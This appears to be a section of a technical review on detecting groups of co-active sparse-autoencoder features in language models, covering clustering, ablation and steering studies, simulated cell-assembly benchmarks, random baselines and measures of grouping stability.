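Li and colleagues looked for very large groups. They ran 50,000 documents from the Pile, a public collection of text, through Gemma 2 2B and recorded the features of layer 12. About 41 of these features are active on an average token. They counted co-occurrences in up to four 256-token blocks per document, then converted the counts into similarity scores and grouped the features with spectral clustering. They called the groups "lobes", by analogy with the brain.

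With two lobes, the features split roughly in half, with one lobe more active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With three lobes, the English lobe divided mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for scientific papers. To label the lobes, Li and colleagues recorded which lobe had the largest share of its features active in each block, then counted how often this was each lobe for each type of document. The labels describe the lobes but are weak evidence that the lobes are functional groups, because grouping features by co-occurrence in long blocks tends to sort them by document type.

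The decoder directions provide a more independent check, since the clustering did not use them. Li and colleagues measured the agreement between lobes and directions in two ways:

- They clustered the features again by the cosine similarity of their directions and calculated the adjusted mutual information between the two sets of clusters. This measures how much one division reveals about the other, with a correction for chance agreement.
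- They trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, using 80% of the features for training and the rest for testing.

They repeated this for five similarity scores: simple matching, Jaccard, Dice, overlap and phi. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five, but phi gave the best agreement on both measures. This is unsurprising with such wide windows, since phi is the only one of the five that corrects for how often each feature is active.

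Li and colleagues also tested both measures against chance. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher with the real labels of the direction-based clusters than with shuffled ones, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with random ones. Co-occurrence and direction are therefore almost certainly related.

But the number of standard deviations is a poor measure of how strong the relationship is. With two equally large lobes and about 3,300 test features, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points, so a classifier with 55% accuracy would be nearly six standard deviations above chance.

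Some agreement is expected even without lobes. The encoder often detects a feature along a direction close to its decoder direction, so features with similar directions tend to respond to the same activation vectors. The fragments of a split feature, such as the seven days of the week, also have similar directions and appear in similar documents. Both controls remove these effects along with any larger structure, so comparing against them cannot show whether the agreement comes from lobes or just from neighbouring features generally tending to be active together.

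Li and colleagues did not intervene on the lobes, so their function remains untested. Testing it would be difficult because each of the two lobes has around 8,000 features, and ablating that many would probably damage the model's output on almost any text. Even if ablating the code lobe harmed code more than prose, this would show only that the model needs some of those features for code, not that they work together.

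### Components found in a single prompt

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, look for much smaller groups, using only a handful of prompts, and test them by intervening on the model. Their prompts each combine a concept, such as China, with a relation, such as capital city. For each prompt, the method has four steps:

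1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active on at least one token.
2. Link two features in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt have a Pearson correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and then any features without links.
4. Take the connected components of the graph. Two features are in the same component if a chain of links connects them.

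This method needs no modularity score or preset number of groups. However, a single link is enough to merge two components, so the result depends heavily on the two thresholds.

High correlations are easy to obtain because the prompts are short. A typical prompt, about 30 tokens long, gives the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, then stops just before the capital of China. If two features are active on the token "China" and nowhere else in the prompt, their correlation is 1, regardless of how strongly they activate or what else they respond to in other texts. A "China component" may therefore include any sparse feature that responds to that token.

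Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, had earlier built a graph of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 Small. They warned that a correlation based on fewer than about ten joint activations might be spurious. Even though they used ten million tokens, 86% of the feature pairs between layers 4 and 5 were active together ten times or fewer. Two features that are active together only on "China" in a short prompt have one joint activation, so a correlation between them might be spurious too.

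Balcells and colleagues also found that many features continue almost unchanged from one layer to the next, probably because the residual stream carries them forward. A feature for panic, for example, had close counterparts in six successive layers, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. When they applied the Leiden algorithm to the whole graph, many of the simpler communities were chains of such copies, one per layer. A component that spans 20 layers may therefore be one concept repeated in each layer rather than 20 features with different roles.

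Deng and colleagues report that the components were very consistent across prompts. The main China component was identical whether the prompt asked about the capital or the currency, and the language components from prompts about China and Nigeria differed by only a few links. This is encouraging, but the prompts shared most of their wording, so many of the same features would be active on the same tokens anyway.

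### Ablation and steering results

Deng and colleagues found that ablating the components changed the model's answers. For the prompt about China's capital, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. After they ablated the China component, the most likely answers were the capitals of other countries, led by Madrid at 39%. When they ablated the capital component instead, the model had no clear answer, and "the" ranked first at 12%. In a prompt for the Spanish translation of "love", ablating the Spanish component made the model repeat the English word.

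They then tried to change the model's answer by ablating a component that matched the prompt and amplifying another one. To amplify a component, they raised each of its features' activations by a fixed share of that feature's highest previously recorded value. When the prompt asked for the main language of China, for example, ablating the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component made the model answer "English". These prompts were direct questions without examples, so the components had to work with wording that Deng and colleagues had not used to find them.

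| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts (10 countries, 3 relations) | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation (11 words, 3 languages) | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation (8 verbs, 5 relations) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong, but 12 of the 270 cases in which only the country changed would count as successes even if the steering did nothing, because both countries have the same correct answer. Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States share an answer for language, and France, Germany and Spain share one for currency.

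Success on the other tasks varied widely around the averages. In translation, steering towards "love" or "learn" always worked, but steering towards "fish" or "here" worked 47% of the time. Among the verbs, success ranged from 83% for "like" to 6% for "possess". Changing the relation to "first letter" worked in 81% of cases and changing it to "capitalise" in 31%, but changing it to "synonym", "antonym" or "past tense" never worked. Choosing a separate steering strength for each relation raised the success rate for "past tense" only to 3% and left it at zero for "synonym" and "antonym".

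The method seems to work best when the relation favours a recognisable set of words, such as capital cities, Spanish words or single letters. Antonyms don't form such a set, because the right answer depends entirely on the verb. Deng and colleagues suggest that attention heads may handle such relations better. The components may mainly determine which subject and which type of answer the rest of the model uses. For instance, after being steered from China's capital to Nigeria's currency, the model still has to retrieve "naira". In some failures, steering seems to change the style of the output but not the task. When steered from past tense to capitalisation, the model wrote "The Past Tense Of The Word".

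Deng and colleagues checked whether ablating components harmed answers to other questions. Ablating country components left accuracy on unrelated country questions at 100% and reduced translation accuracy only to 93%. Ablating translation components reduced accuracy on other translations to 83% and did not affect the other two tasks. Ablating verb components reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts, 64% on translation and 63% on other verb questions, so much of its effect is general damage to the model.

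The country results also held in the larger Gemma 2 9B, with success rates of 93% for countries, 97% for relations and 92% for both together. The method did much worse with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but learn to predict a feed-forward block's output from its input. Changing the target language worked in only 27% of cases with transcoders, compared with 98% with the autoencoders. Deng and colleagues think one cause is that the transcoders fail to reconstruct some information. Another possible cause is that transcoder features capture only what each feed-forward block adds, so ablating them can't remove a concept that is already in the residual stream.

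### How much of the success comes from co-activation

Usually only two or three of a prompt's components had a large effect when ablated, and Deng and colleagues used these effects to choose which ones to steer with. For countries, they chose components whose ablation changed the answer in a sensible way. For translation, they combined several influential components. For verbs, they used each prompt's own components because these steered best. The success rates therefore apply to components selected for their effects, and a typical co-activation component would do much worse.

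They also searched over steering strengths, and the table shows only the results for the strengths with the highest success rates. The choice of strength matters little for changing the target language, where success stayed above 90% for strengths from 20% to 45% of the recorded maximum. It matters a lot for changing the word to translate, where success fell from 75% at a strength of 5% to 18% at 15%.

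Selection alone is unlikely to explain the country results, because an arbitrary set of features would hardly make the model give Nigeria's capital, currency and language when asked about other countries. The components clearly carry information about particular countries, but correlations may not have been needed to find them. A simpler method would take every sparse feature that is active on a country's name, without building a graph. If this worked equally well, the links between features would add nothing.

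Searching the features' written descriptions would not be enough. None of the components from prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland.

Deng and colleagues propose automating the selection in future work. They would rank components by the KL divergence each one causes and keep the features that recur across prompts. This would remove the need for judgement but still select components by their effects. One could choose the selection rule and the steering strength using half of the countries, then measure success on the other half.

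Deng and colleagues also compared each whole component with the single feature in it that had the largest effect on its own. On country facts, whole components achieved 96% for concepts, 93% for relations and 90% for both together, while single features achieved 83%, 83% and 75%. They conclude that the model represents concepts across groups of features.

The gap of 10 to 15 points supports this, but it could also arise because a component acts on many layers, whereas a single feature acts on only one. If most of a component's features are copies of each other, the component may do better simply because it repeats the same intervention. Steering with one feature and its closest copies in other layers would test this. Each version should have its own steering strength, since a feature acting alone may need a higher one. The existing comparison also leaves out translation and verbs, where the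 components worked less reliably.

The method also leaves out common features by design. Deng and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that ablating these features made the output incoherent, so the components lack some of the features the model depends on most.

### Feature families

Some groups of features have a hierarchical structure that ordinary clustering can miss. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for "feature families", each with a general parent feature and several more specific children. They trained autoencoders on embeddings of about 425,000 abstracts from astronomy and machine learning papers. Each embedding is a vector that summarises a whole abstract. They counted two features as co-active if both were active on the same abstract.

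In a family of this kind, the children are often active with the parent but rarely with each other, so the co-activation graph looks like a star. A family with one parent and five children has only five of the 15 possible links. A method that looks for densely connected groups, such as the Constant Potts Model, would break up this family at any density threshold above one third.

O'Neill and colleagues kept the strongest links that connect the features without forming loops, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. They took the families from the resulting tree. They could also find smaller families that overlapped with the first ones by removing the parents and repeating the procedure. The median family had five to seven features.

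In the smallest astronomy dictionary, parents and children were active together about 11 times as often as pairs of children. In the machine learning dictionaries, the ratio ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. These ratios are hard to interpret because a parent is always more common than its children. If all the features were independent and the parent were ten times as common as each child, the ratio would be ten. The ratio would need to be clearly higher than the parent's frequency divided by a child's to be evidence of a family.

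O'Neill and colleagues changed the features of a search query and asked a language model to work out from the new results which topic they had strengthened or weakened. Changing a whole family of features was about as accurate as changing a single feature. Changing a family did better than rewriting the query in words only at weakening a topic.

Symmetric scores such as phi cannot show which feature is more general, so Balcells and colleagues used two one-way measures. Sufficiency is how often the later feature is active when the earlier one is, and necessity is how often the earlier feature is active when the later one is. Suppose an earlier layer has a feature for European cities that is active on 1,000 tokens, and the next layer has a Paris feature that is active on 200 of those tokens and nowhere else. Necessity is then 1 and sufficiency is 0.2, so the Paris feature is more specific.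 In GPT-2 Small, they traced a feature for "evidence" in general to a later-layer feature for evidence in court.

### Filtering features by subject

Winnicki and colleagues reduced the large number of features by removing most of them before building a graph. They compared activations on a biology textbook with those on world history and geology textbooks, and kept the features more characteristic of biology. They then used an automated review to check whether each feature's concept appeared in the sentences that activated it and belonged to biology. They linked the remaining features by Jaccard similarity, counting two as co-active if they were present in the same sentence, paragraph, subchapter or chapter.

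The graph followed the organisation of the textbook much better when the window was narrow:

| Co-active in the same | Link weight between features of the same chapter |
|---|---|
| Sentence | 87% |
| Paragraph | 81% |
| Subchapter | 58% |
| Chapter | 23% |

A feature counts as present in a chapter if it is active in any of the chapter's sentences, so unrelated features can look similar, as they do with wide blocks of tokens.

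The good results at the sentence level are partly due to how Winnicki and colleagues filtered the features. Their filter favoured features whose activity was concentrated in particular parts of the book, and such features tend to form groups that match the chapters, even though chapter labels were not used to build the graph. Repeating the analysis without this part of the filter would show how much structure comes from co-activation alone. Winnicki and colleagues did not test whether the groups affect the model's output, and they don't claim that the graph shows causes.

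### NeuroCogMap

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, group features from many layers by their responses to a wide range of tasks. They collected datasets for 45 abilities from the research literature and averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of the answers. They then used a clustering method similar to k-means, with a small penalty for grouping features from distant layers. In Gemma 2 2B, this produced 270 groups, which they call "parcels" after the regions in brain maps.

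Sun and colleagues drop rare features, keeping only those active in more than 3% of sentences in the Gemma models, whereas Deng and colleagues drop common ones. A feature active on a random 0.1% of tokens would be active in about 2% of 20-token sentences, so Sun and colleagues would drop it and Deng and colleagues could keep it. The two methods may therefore find different groups in the same model simply because they start from different features.

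The choice of 270 also depended partly on readability. Sun and colleagues tried every multiple of ten from 10 to 300 and scored each result. Cluster quality made up forty percent of the score. The rest depended on how specific and accurate the parcel descriptions were and how little they overlapped, as judged largely by a language model. So 270 is a reasonable choice for a readable map, but it isn't evidence that the model has 270 functional units.

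The parcels do capture some regularities. Their written descriptions helped predict which parcels would be active on 40 held-out datasets, better than descriptions of random clusters did. When Sun and colleagues used the descriptions to match parcels across models, the activity of matched parcels was more strongly correlated than that of random pairs.

The evidence from interventions is harder to assess. Suppressing parcels linked to an ability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels. But Sun and colleagues had partly chosen those links by measuring how steering each parcel changed the probability of correct answers, so the test partly repeats the selection. In another experiment, they amplified each parcel and measured whether the output moved closer to the parcel's description. They used the best result from several steering strengths and excluded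 examples in which the text did not change. This method can show that a parcel can influence the output in the expected direction, but it overstates how reliably the parcel does so.

### Links that survive resampling

Most of the graphs above come from a single pass over the data, so it is hard to tell which links are due to chance. One solution is to build the graph many times from different random samples and keep only the links that recur. Repeating this with shuffled data shows how many links would recur by chance.

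This also works with methods that try to remove indirect links. Lasso regression, for example, predicts each feature's activity from that of other features, with a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero. Two features get a link only if each helps to predict the other after the regression has accounted for the remaining candidates. A trial on one layer of Gemma 2 27B, with about 131,000 features and 30 random samples, gave these results:

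| Samples in which a link appears | Links in real data | Links expected from shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

Almost all the links that appear only once could be due to chance, but requiring a second appearance reduces the expected share of false links to about 3.5%. Requiring all 30 appearances leaves only 302 links among 227 features. Some of these links form small groups with a clear theme, such as possessive pronouns or phrases with "has been", while many connect near-duplicate features. The links that pass this strictest rule are reliable but mostly reflect basic grammar.

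A link that appears in every sample can still come from a shared context. In the earlier example, two units are active only on code, each on a random half of it. If the dictionary also has a feature for code in general, the regression can use it to account for the two units being active in the same texts, and the link disappears. If the dictionary has no such feature, or if absorption has broken it up, the link will keep appearing as long as the samples contain code.

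## Recovery of known ensembles and comparison with random baselines

Nobody knows the true ensembles in a brain or a language model, so researchers can't check directly whether a method has found them. They can instead plant known groups in simulated data and see how many the method recovers. They can also run the method on both a real network and a version of that network with random parts. If the random version scores about as well, a high score is weak evidence that the method has found real structure.

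### Cell assemblies in simulated recordings

Mölter and colleagues tested eight assembly-detection algorithms on simulated calcium imaging. By default, a recording lasted an hour and covered 469 cells, with ten assemblies of 16 cells on average and almost no overlap. Each cell fired at random, at a background rate of one to six spikes per second. About once every 100 seconds, all members of an assembly fired six times as fast for half a second. Cells outside the assemblies had equally strong bursts at unrelated times, so members could be distinguished only by the timing of their bursts. The simulation then converted the spikes into a fluorescent signal that fades by half every second.

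The Best Match score compares the true assemblies with the ones an algorithm finds. For each true assembly A, it takes the highest Jaccard similarity between A's members and those of any found assembly B. It does the same in the other direction and averages all the results:

score = [Σ_A max_B J(A, B) + Σ_B max_A J(A, B)] / (number of true assemblies + number found)

A perfect result scores 1, while ten random groups of 16 cells would score about 0.06. The score penalises both missing and extra assemblies. An algorithm that finds all ten assemblies exactly but adds ten random groups scores about 0.69, and one that finds only five, also exactly, scores about 0.68. Telling these cases apart requires the number of assemblies found as well as the score.

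Similarity graph clustering and ICA with circular shifts did best overall. Both found the right number of assemblies, with largely the right members, whether the recording had 217 cells or 919. ICA with the Marchenko–Pastur bound did about as well once Mölter and colleagues had filtered out the components that looked like noise. Frequent item set mining found more and more assemblies as the number of cells grew, although there were always ten. So did the original version of Promax, which also used the Marchenko–Pastur bound but rotates principal components differently from ICA. An algorithm based on singular value decomposition (SVD) found the right number of assemblies at every array size but often the wrong members.

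The better algorithms also had limits:

- **Size:** They did poorly on the smallest assemblies, which averaged six cells. By the detection formula in the section on cell assemblies, a six-cell assembly needs pairwise correlations three times as high as a 16-cell one.
- **Overlap:** Every algorithm's score fell as assemblies shared more cells, up to an average of 35% of the smaller assembly. This is a concern for artificial neurons in superposition, which may overlap much more.
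- **Repetition:** The number of assemblies found became steady only after about 18 activations of each assembly.
- **Strength:** The algorithms found nothing if members less than doubled their firing rate, and needed roughly a fourfold increase to do well.
- **Noise:** Similarity graph clustering and both versions of ICA stayed close to a perfect score until the noise had a standard deviation of about twice the signal from a single spike.

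The simulations also suited similarity graph clustering, which assumes that only one assembly is active at a time, because the other nine were silent during about 96% of an assembly's activations.

### A test on zebrafish

Mölter and colleagues then recorded 160 cells in a zebrafish larva's optic tectum, a visual area of the brain. They showed the fish a black spot at 11 positions, 20 times each. For every position, they defined a reference assembly as the cells that responded to it much more strongly than the average across positions. They expected an algorithm to find between 8 and 11 assemblies, because the responses to three of the positions were weak and overlapped.

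| Algorithm | Simulated recordings | Assemblies found in the zebrafish |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity graph clustering | Right number, accurate members | 8 |
| ICA, circular shifts | Right number, accurate members | 5 |
| ICA, Marchenko–Pastur bound | Right number, accurate members | 2 |
| Promax, circular shifts | Accurate, but slightly too few in large arrays | 5 |
| SVD | Right number or too few, inaccurate members | 5 |
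| CORE, which clusters typical activity patterns | Usually the right number, but too many when there were many assemblies | 1 |
| Promax, Marchenko–Pastur bound | Usually too many | 16 |
| Frequent item set mining | Usually too many | 27 |

Similarity graph clustering also matched the reference assemblies best under most ways of setting the membership cutoff. The two versions of ICA were nearly tied in the simulations, but in the fish one found five assemblies and the other found two, so success on simulated data doesn't guarantee success on a real recording.

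The fish experiment is only a partial check, because the reference assemblies are averages of responses to a stimulus. If the cells also formed groups unrelated to the spots, an algorithm that correctly found them would score lower. Showing one spot at a time again favours an algorithm designed for one active assembly at a time.

### Planted features for sparse autoencoders

Simulations for sparse autoencoders plant directions instead of lists of cells. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) assigned 3,200 features random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and target number of active features. Nobody knows either value for a real model.

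The tests covered four autoencoder designs: TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features over a batch of inputs instead of the number on each input. Matryoshka autoencoders must also reconstruct the data using only the first part of the dictionary, which pushes common, general features to the front. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any learned direction.

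In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. With the frequencies that Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activations, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct the data fairly well without learning most of the features. Missing a rare feature hardly affects the average error, but it matters if a researcher is looking for that feature.

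The simulation is also harder than it may seem, because many features are active at once. With 20 random directions active in 100 dimensions, the interference along any one direction has a standard deviation of about 0.45, compared with a typical feature strength of 1. In the version with equally common features, I roughly estimate that even an encoder that knew every true direction, with a threshold high enough to miss half the active ones, would produce several false alarms for each correct detection. TopK's near-perfect result shows that an autoencoder can learn the directions anyway, but the others may have failed as much because of this crowding as because of their designs.

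*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger and less crowded benchmark, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. Interference relative to feature strength is about half as large. Two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature can be active only if its general parent is, and features with the same parent are never active together. Other correlations link features across the whole set. These relations test autoencoders on the kinds of co-occurrence that cause absorption and merging.

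They trained autoencoders with 4,096 dictionary features, deliberately too few, on 200 million samples, and scored them in two ways:

- The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each learned direction with a different true feature so that the total similarity is as high as possible, then averages the cosine similarities. Random directions would score nearly 0.15, because with so many true features there is usually one fairly close by.
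- The F1 score measures whether a dictionary feature is active on the same samples as the true feature closest to it. It combines the share of its activations that are correct with the share of the true feature's activations that it catches.

Matryoshka autoencoders scored best on both measures, with an F1 of up to 0.88, although they reconstructed the data relatively poorly. Linear classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974, so the information needed to detect the features was linearly readable, and the autoencoders failed to extract some of it.

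The matching pursuit autoencoder picks one feature, subtracts its contribution, and then picks the next from what remains. It gave the best reconstructions but poor MCC and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. Strengthening the correlations between features also raised the explained variance of most designs and slightly lowered their F1 scores, probably because the autoencoders merged correlated features.

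Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. They averaged, over the true features, the cosine similarity with the closest learned direction:

| Design | 20 active features | 100 active features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Matryoshka came last here but first in the original study, which did not include plain TopK. The two studies used different measures and training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adjusted several settings for the benchmark and added a term to the Matryoshka loss that revives unused features, while Korznikov and colleagues kept the settings from their own simulation. Training can evidently matter as much as design, so neither study settles which design recovers features best.

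### Random parts in a real model

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with three baselines:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random initial directions, while the encoder learns when to activate them.
- A soft-frozen decoder can learn, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder can learn.

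They trained these on 500 million tokens, mainly on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 73,728 dictionary features, and used three tests besides reconstruction. To test interpretability, one language model described a feature from the texts that activated it most, and another used the description to predict which new texts would activate it. In sparse probing, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a profession or a language, from the activity of a single dictionary feature. To test causal editing, they replaced, for example, some of the features active on "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether this changed the country the model gave but not the language.

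The headline scores of the baselines are close to those of trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these are the scores of the best baseline on each test, and no single baseline achieved all of them. The BatchTopK results show the differences:

| BatchTopK, Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one feature | Sparse probing, five features | Causal editing |
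|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, fully trained autoencoders explained significantly more variance than the baselines in all 30 comparisons. They also did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Saying that the baselines "match" trained autoencoders therefore overstates most of these results, although the gaps are much smaller than one would expect if the tests mainly measured what training adds.

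The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to 0.6 with almost any feature it needs to represent, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a direction this restricted has practically no chance of reaching a similarity of 0.8 with an arbitrary true feature, but it can still learn a useful partial match. They also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.31 with the target. The causal editing score fell only to 0.68 under that limit, and this result is harder to dismiss.

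Both decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder, so a feature could become an excellent detector of French text even if its decoder direction is meaningless. The frozen encoder is the stricter test of whether activity patterns need to be learned, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where guessing would give 0.5. Its one-feature probing score of 0.64 is still well above chance, but with 73,728 random detectors to choose from, at least one is likely to correlate with almost any concept.

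A researcher who searches thousands of candidate ensembles for the one that best tracks a concept is guaranteed some success by chance, so a fair baseline has to search equally many random candidates.

### Whether benchmark scores track recovery

When random parts score well, the tests may be at fault. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked this by training 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs and seven levels of sparsity. The true features are known, so Chanin could measure how well each dictionary recovered them and check whether synthetic versions of common tests ranked the dictionaries in the same order. The comparison also included damaged dictionaries and a perfect one made from the true features.

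Sparse probing tracked recovery fairly well. With 16 dictionary features per probe, its rank correlation with MCC was 0.49 for single true features and 0.87 for combinations of them. But on single features, almost every trained dictionary had an accuracy above 99%, while MCC scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so a dictionary can look nearly perfect on this test even when its directions are far from the true ones.

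Two tests that use ablation did much worse. Targeted probe perturbation ablates the features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and measures whether this harms recognition of that class more than the others. With ten features ablated, its rank correlation with MCC was −0.03. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two attributes, such as profession and gender. It ablates the features most associated with the unwanted attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. Its correlation was 0.65 with ten features ablated but −0.64 with 500, where better dictionaries tended to score worse. Even with ten features ablated, the perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones.

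On Gemma, both scores fell over the course of training when Chanin ablated 500 features, although training should improve the dictionary. A likely reason is that a good dictionary stores the unwanted attribute in very few features, so ablating 500 mostly removes information the classifier needs. The same problem could affect any ablation experiment that fixes the number of units in advance.

Chanin also tried two damaged versions of a public Gemma dictionary. One kept the encoder but shuffled the decoder directions among the features. The other had random weights throughout, with its threshold set so that the same number of features were active.

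| Test on Gemma 2 2B | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five features | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Spurious correlation removal, ten features | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, ten features | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Shuffling the decoder did not change the probing or interpretability scores, because neither test uses the decoder. This explains much of the frozen decoder's success in the other study, which used a test that ignores the decoder. Causal editing does use the decoder, and on this layer the frozen decoder scored clearly worse on that test than the trained one. Fully random weights lowered every score, but the probing and interpretability scores stayed high enough that someone without a baseline might mistake the random dictionary for a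 mediocre trained one.

The probing scores are also noisy. From repeated runs on one Gemma dictionary, Chanin estimates that two one-feature probing scores must differ by about 0.035 for a single run of each to distinguish them. The headline gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise, but a small gap on a noisy test doesn't rule out a real difference.

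Chanin's validity check could not cover interpretability or causal editing, because synthetic features have no meaning in language. Its results also depend on the simulation. When Chanin changed how often features were active or how much their strength varied, the correlation among the trained dictionaries between spurious correlation removal and MCC ranged from −0.10 to 0.90.

### Comparing the families of methods

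It would be wrong to conclude from these studies that ICA recovers nearly everything and sparse autoencoders recover 8%, because they planted very different structures:

| | Mölter and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded units or dimensions | 469 | 100 | 768 |
| Planted groups or features | 10 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Typically active at once | 0 or 1 | 20 | 34 |
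| Form of a group | List of cells | Signed weights on every dimension | Signed weights on every dimension |

ICA returns at most one component per dimension, so it could recover no more than 100 of the 3,200 features that Korznikov and colleagues planted, or about 3%. Dividing the 100 dimensions into separate groups has the same limit. Even the weaker autoencoders recovered more than that when some features were much more common than others, but they recovered almost nothing when all the features were equally common. One of Mölter and colleagues' default recordings would give an autoencoder only 7,200 time steps to learn from, compared with the 200 million samples in SynthSAEBench, and nobody seems to have tested how well autoencoders would do with so few.

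The scores also cannot be compared directly. If a true group has 16 equally weighted units and a method returns 16 equally weighted units, 12 of them correct, the cosine similarity is 0.75 but the Jaccard similarity is 0.60. For groups of equal size, a cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to a Jaccard similarity of 0.67. The Best Match score also penalises invented groups, whereas the recovery measure of Korznikov and colleagues uses only the closest match to each true feature, so the rest of the dictionary does not affect it.

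No published study appears to have run graph clustering, cell-assembly detection and sparse autoencoders on the same planted data. The closest is *Sparse convolutional coding for neuronal ensemble identification* (Peter, Durstewitz and colleagues, 2016). Its method is related to dictionary learning, but each element is a pattern of spikes across neurons and time. The paper compares this method with PCA, ICA, another matrix factorisation that allows for time, and a very simple graph that links each neuron to the one it correlates with most. The simulated recordings had 50 neurons and 1,000 time bins, and some neurons belonged to several ensembles.

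When the members of an ensemble fired in the same bin, the new dictionary learning method did about as well as the best alternative, while PCA's results varied widely. This synchronous case is the closest match to co-activation on a single token. When an ensemble's activity was spread over seven bins, the other factorisation still found some of the associations, but at 21 bins only the new method recovered most of them. The comparison scored only whether pairs of neurons belonged together, so it gives little evidence of whether a method separated overlapping groups.

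The families are closer in theory than this gap in testing suggests. *A Clustering Approach to Learn Sparsely-Used Overcomplete Dictionaries* (2013) learns a dictionary by building a graph that links strongly correlated samples. Samples that share a dictionary element form a clique, so finding the elements means finding overlapping communities. Similarity graph clustering also finds communities in a graph, but its communities don't overlap. The theoretical argument assumes noiseless data and little overlap between communities, and real activations may satisfy neither condition.

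## Stability across seeds, datasets and settings

Real networks have no planted groups to recover. Researchers can still check whether a method finds the same groups again after they change something that shouldn't matter, such as the random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). At least four things can change:

| What changes | What stays the same | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
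| Seed of the grouping algorithm | Graph, network, data | The algorithm reaches the same solution each time |
| Seed of the dictionary | Network, data | The features don't depend on the autoencoder's random starting weights |
| Seed of the network | Architecture, training data | Separately trained networks develop the same units or groups |
| Data | Network | The groups don't depend on one sample or kind of text |

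Agreement under one of these changes is weak evidence of agreement under the others. Leiden might return the same communities in 100 runs on one graph of dictionary features, even if a dictionary trained with another seed would lack half of those features.

### Comparing two groupings

The simplest measure of agreement between two groupings is the Rand index, the share of all pairs of units that both groupings put together or both separate. Suppose one run divides six units as 123|456 and another as 124|356. Of the 15 pairs, both runs put two together (1 with 2, and 5 with 6) and separate five, so the Rand index is 7/15, or 0.47.

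This looks like moderate agreement, but two random divisions into threes would score 0.52 on average. The adjusted Rand index (ARI) corrects for chance:

ARI = (T − E) / (½(P₁ + P₂) − E), with E = P₁P₂/M

Here T is the number of pairs that are together in both groupings, P₁ and P₂ are the numbers together in each, and M is the number of all pairs. In the example, T is 2, P₁ and P₂ are 6, and E is 2.4, so the ARI is −0.4/3.6 = −0.11. Identical groupings score 1. Six units can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways. When each division is compared with 123|456, one scores 1 and the other nine score −0.11, so the average score is zero.

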